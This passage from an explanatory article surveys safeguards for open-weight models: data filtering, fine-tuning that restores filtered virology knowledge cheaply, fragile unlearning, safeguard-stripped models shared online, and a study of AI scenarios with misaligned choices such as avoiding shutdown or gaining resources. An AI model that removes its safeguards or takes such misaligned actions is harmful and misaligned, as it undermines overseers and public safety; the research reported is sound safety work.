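Another test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124. The removal had no significant effect in models of 150 million parameters or fewer. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models handled best. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so the filter's value depends heavily on the virus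 of concern.

The mutation test also gives a rough measure of how much a model can infer from related knowledge. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For the filtered models it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%). On other proteins, the two groups gained about the same. The larger filtered models learned something about viruses from the rest of biology, but they fell further behind the unfiltered ones as size increased.

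Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. These results partly meet O'Brien's call for scaling laws and support the reader who told him they had become "more bullish" on filtering. They also count against the simplest form of the reconstruction objection. But all these models are far smaller than Kimi, and a protein model can't reason toward an answer as a large language model can.

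Fine-tuning on the removed viral families restored almost all the performance lost to filtering. The most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one AI chip and cost between $47 and $79. Even fine-tuning on laboratory data for non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, closed 63% of that model's original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations. The same data also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead. AISI described filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

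These results apply only partly to language models, mainly because of differences in how available the data is. Most viral sequences are public, so the researchers left the cost of finding and preparing them out of their estimate. They accept that this omission may not be reasonable for other kinds of model. O'Brien and his coauthors had hoped that this cost would stop attackers. The protein study shows how little protection a filter gives once an attacker has the data, at least for small models.

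Larger protein models would cost more to restore. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a protein model with as many parameters as Kimi, about a thousand times the largest one tested, would cost roughly $80,000 to restore. This crude extrapolation suggests that the cost would deter an amateur but not a well-funded group.

Maiwald and colleagues also write that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. The 2025 attack cost about that much but only partly reversed the filter. The protein models may have recovered more fully because their team fine-tuned them on the same families it had removed. The language team had about 24,000 papers to make up for the millions of documents its filter had removed, even if most of those documents were harmless.

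The protein study also offers some hope for controlling dangerous data. Its models needed sequences from a virus family to model that family well, and did not readily learn this from other viruses. The authors suggest restricting access to such data or to the models themselves. Restricting access could work for new viral sequences that laboratories have not yet published, but it is much harder for research papers that are already public, because an attacker's agent can find and read them.

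## Tamper resistance as a research priority

When the dangerous papers are already public, any protection has to be in the model itself. O'Brien wants a model that can neither learn a forbidden subject after release nor reason about it when a user supplies the material. He considers the problem "bottlenecked on science rather than scaling known techniques", so a developer could filter training data far more aggressively and still not solve it.

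### What a safeguard can achieve

O'Brien and colleagues aimed for what EleutherAI calls resistance, which makes an attacker use more effort, data or computing, rather than robustness, which would hold against any amount of good data. Casper and colleagues, with O'Brien as second author, wrote in March 2026 that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

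O'Brien's autumn post is better read as a call for safeguards that are much harder to defeat, because his own March paper rules out what he literally asks for. Anyone who holds the weights can overwrite them completely, so defeating a safeguard can never be harder than training a new model from scratch. The 2025 attack on filtering used only about 0.2% as much computing as pretraining, so safeguards could become much harder to defeat before reaching that limit.

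The safeguard also has to leave the model useful to everybody else. People download weights partly to teach a model new things, and a model that couldn't learn new biology would be of little use to a vaccine laboratory.

### Unlearning that lasts

Of the 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues list, unlearning is the closest to O'Brien's first demand. Unlearning is training that removes or suppresses knowledge a model already has. Researchers have tried cutting out parts of the network, adding noise to its internal activity on the forbidden subject, and simulating attacks during training so that the finished model resists them. None of these methods has withstood more than several hundred steps in outside tests. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper put the limit lower, at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". Methods that last longer tend to damage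 the model's general knowledge and fluency.

One weakness of rehearsal is that each method has trained against only a narrow class of attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest using a wider variety of attacks, and running the defensive training for much longer or starting it during pretraining. Another idea is to study the filtered models from 2025 to see what a network looks like internally when it truly lacks some knowledge, and then design unlearning to produce the same internal state. They acknowledge that post-training may be unable to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply.

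Work published since then has not clearly changed this. In May, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported that current safeguards improve baseline safety but leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in the model. In September, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) set a goal very close to O'Brien's: a released model should stay normally useful but fail to acquire a chosen capability from new training data. This is the inventors' own work, not an independent test, so several hundred steps still seems to be the best independently tested result for post-training defenses.

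In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* still described filtering as one of the most promising safeguards so far, despite the results for protein models. It also mentioned that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights, the habit O'Brien worries about.

### Supplied material

O'Brien's second demand, a model that can't use dangerous material supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool, has received even less attention. Casper and colleagues knew of no defense of this kind that survives tampering.

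They also point out that nobody had measured how much a lack of knowledge limits a large model that can search. Human experts find answers online more easily than novices do, partly because they know what to look for. Like a novice, a filtered model might choose the wrong papers or miss the detail that matters. The 2025 open-book exam couldn't test this because it provided each model with the right abstract.

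If filtered models turn out to be poor researchers, O'Brien's current view of filtering is too pessimistic. The 2025 models are too weak to run a search, so the experiment needs a more capable pair, one filtered and one unfiltered.

### Testing before release

A developer can at least find out what tampering would do before publishing the weights. In OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave the biology version a web browser. This combined new training with outside material, the pairing that beat every defense in *Deep Ignorance*. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its high-risk threshold.

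*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of hands-on biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test, open and closed, were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published tests of this kind. They had read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded text models released in 2025, each from a different organization. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, if only in a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report covered tampering tests, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

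That count dates from October 2025, and gpt-oss may no longer be alone. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) commits the company to robust safety testing and explains how it assessed its own open model, Inkling, though general safety testing is not the same as adversarial fine-tuning, which tries to train dangerous capabilities back into a model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary test before open release. They also argue that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open models, since they can't rely on monitoring or account bans to catch what the tests miss.

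The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. The GLM-4.5 report was one of the ten that Casper and colleagues read, and it mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard they looked for. Z.AI has changed its position, at least on paper, but its next technical report will be better evidence of whether its practice has changed.

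### Facts and dispositions

Filtering training data has worked better at keeping dangerous knowledge out of models than at preventing bad behavior. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two other teams' studies of removing toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After ordinary safety training, the filtered models sometimes resisted attacks less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on one of these sets of models and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning either.

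They suspect the difference lies in how much knowledge each behavior requires. The result of a particular virology experiment appears in few documents, and a model trained without them has no other source for it. Writing an insult takes only ordinary words and a hostile tone. A model trained on a lot of abusive text may also be easier to teach not to produce it, because it can recognize what to avoid.

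This hypothesis doesn't cover every case. Casper and colleagues note that filtering has lasted better for whole scientific fields than for niche scientific topics, but a niche topic is precise knowledge too. Perhaps a model can fill a small gap from the neighboring material, so the size of the gap may matter as well as the kind of knowledge.

### Teaching better behavior with training text

O'Brien's next project was *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a six-author paper that examined whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. The team compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, the same size as the *Deep Ignorance* models. One was trained on ordinary text. For another, the team removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic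 documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations make bad choices (for one model) or good choices (for the other).

The test has 4,174 short scenarios, which Claude wrote from AI safety articles and a textbook. Each offers two actions, and the misaligned one would help an AI gain resources, say, or avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions. The team wrote none for the textbook questions, to see whether any effect would carry over. Tice and colleagues report these rates of misaligned choices before post-training:

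| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The ordinary model was not far from that, and the stories of bad AI moved it only to about 50%. The evidence that stories of good AI help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that extra stories of bad AI hurt. The drop to 6% on the textbook questions also suggests that the model learned more than a set of answers, although Claude wrote both groups of questions in the same format.

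O'Brien has called the gain from filtering modest. He wrote that the team did not make filtering a central recommendation because adding positive text helped much more.

The effect persisted through ordinary later training. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with positive stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless code and quiz questions left these rates roughly unchanged. Adding the stories lowered the average score on general ability tests by two to four points. The team also got most of the benefit by adding the stories only in the last 1% of base-model training.

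Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on subtly bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Every model became misaligned far beyond the subject of the advice, an effect called emergent misalignment, and the positive stories did not consistently prevent this. O'Brien later wrote that follow-up work on explaining away misaligned behavior during training had produced modestly positive results but was "not production-ready yet".

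This approach could help a hospital adapt an open-weight model to its own paperwork without making the model behave worse. It would not stop someone who wants a badly behaved model, or protect a business that fine-tunes on poor advice by mistake. It also leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so it does little to prevent misuse.

Even the evidence for defending against the model's own misbehavior is preliminary. The models were small and answered single questions with two options. They also did not go through reinforcement learning, which Geodesic suspects causes much of the trouble in advanced models.

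### Who should do the work

In the EleutherAI article, O'Brien and his coauthors explain why there had been so little public research on filtering. Companies have the computing power and expertise, but they keep their pretraining methods private to protect their competitive position and avoid copyright suits. Academics and non-profits lack these reasons for secrecy, but until recently they could rarely afford the experiments. The article encourages them to start now that computing is cheaper and the tools are better. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000 to train from scratch.

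In 2026, O'Brien appealed to the developers of open models, and the two positions are reasonably compatible. Outsiders can find out what works on small models and publish all of it, but only a company like Moonshot can apply the result to a model like Kimi or find out whether it still works at that size.

The companies have weak reasons to pay for this research. Casper and colleagues describe it as high-risk with limited reward, since any technical safeguard will be partial. They add that some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of outsiders who test their safeguards in good faith. If the companies believe O'Brien's warning that fear of dangerous capabilities could end the open-weight ecosystem, they have a selfish reason to invest.

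### Whether resistance would deter anyone

Even if tamper-resistance research goes well, it might not stop a capable attacker, because thousands of steps of fine-tuning cost so little. Tse and colleagues think the barrier is higher for the largest models, because few people have the hardware and skill to fine-tune or even run them.

But they also point out that a single tampered copy can spread to many users, so only the first attacker has to do the work of removing the safeguard. In his talk, Casper mentions about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people have deliberately altered to lack safeguards. An amateur who could never assemble the training data might download a copy from someone who had. A safeguard therefore has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share the result, which is much harder than deterring the typical misuser.

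This seems to be the most serious objection to O'Brien's program. Its strength depends on how many people would do the sharing. Stripping out refusals is easy and popular, but restoring knowledge of pathogens takes specialist work, and a hosting site would have good reason to remove the resulting model.

To remove a modified model, a hosting site would first have to recognize it. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to trace modified models, such as hiding an identifying mark in the weights or using the weights to infer which model was derived from which. Ordinary changes, including fine-tuning, can erase current marks. Tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods don't handle models merged from several parent models. None of these methods would detect a copy that someone keeps on a private machine.

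A related technique could one day let a developer prove that it had left certain data out of training. This would help when outsiders can't inspect a developer's filter, as with OpenAI's. For a large model, such a proof still requires far too much computation.

Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can see how people use a model while they can still change their release plans. The simplest version is a limited test with selected users. In another, the developer publishes most of the network and keeps a few layers on its own server. This slows the model down, because the user's machine must contact the server repeatedly as the model generates text. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Thinking Machines now favors staged releases, choosing at each point the most open option that the evidence supports.

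A release stage has to last long enough for someone to find the problem. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, the day of Constantin's report, and published the weights twelve days later. The report of GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits came about two months or more after that model's release, so a twelve-day delay would probably have ended well before anyone knew about them.
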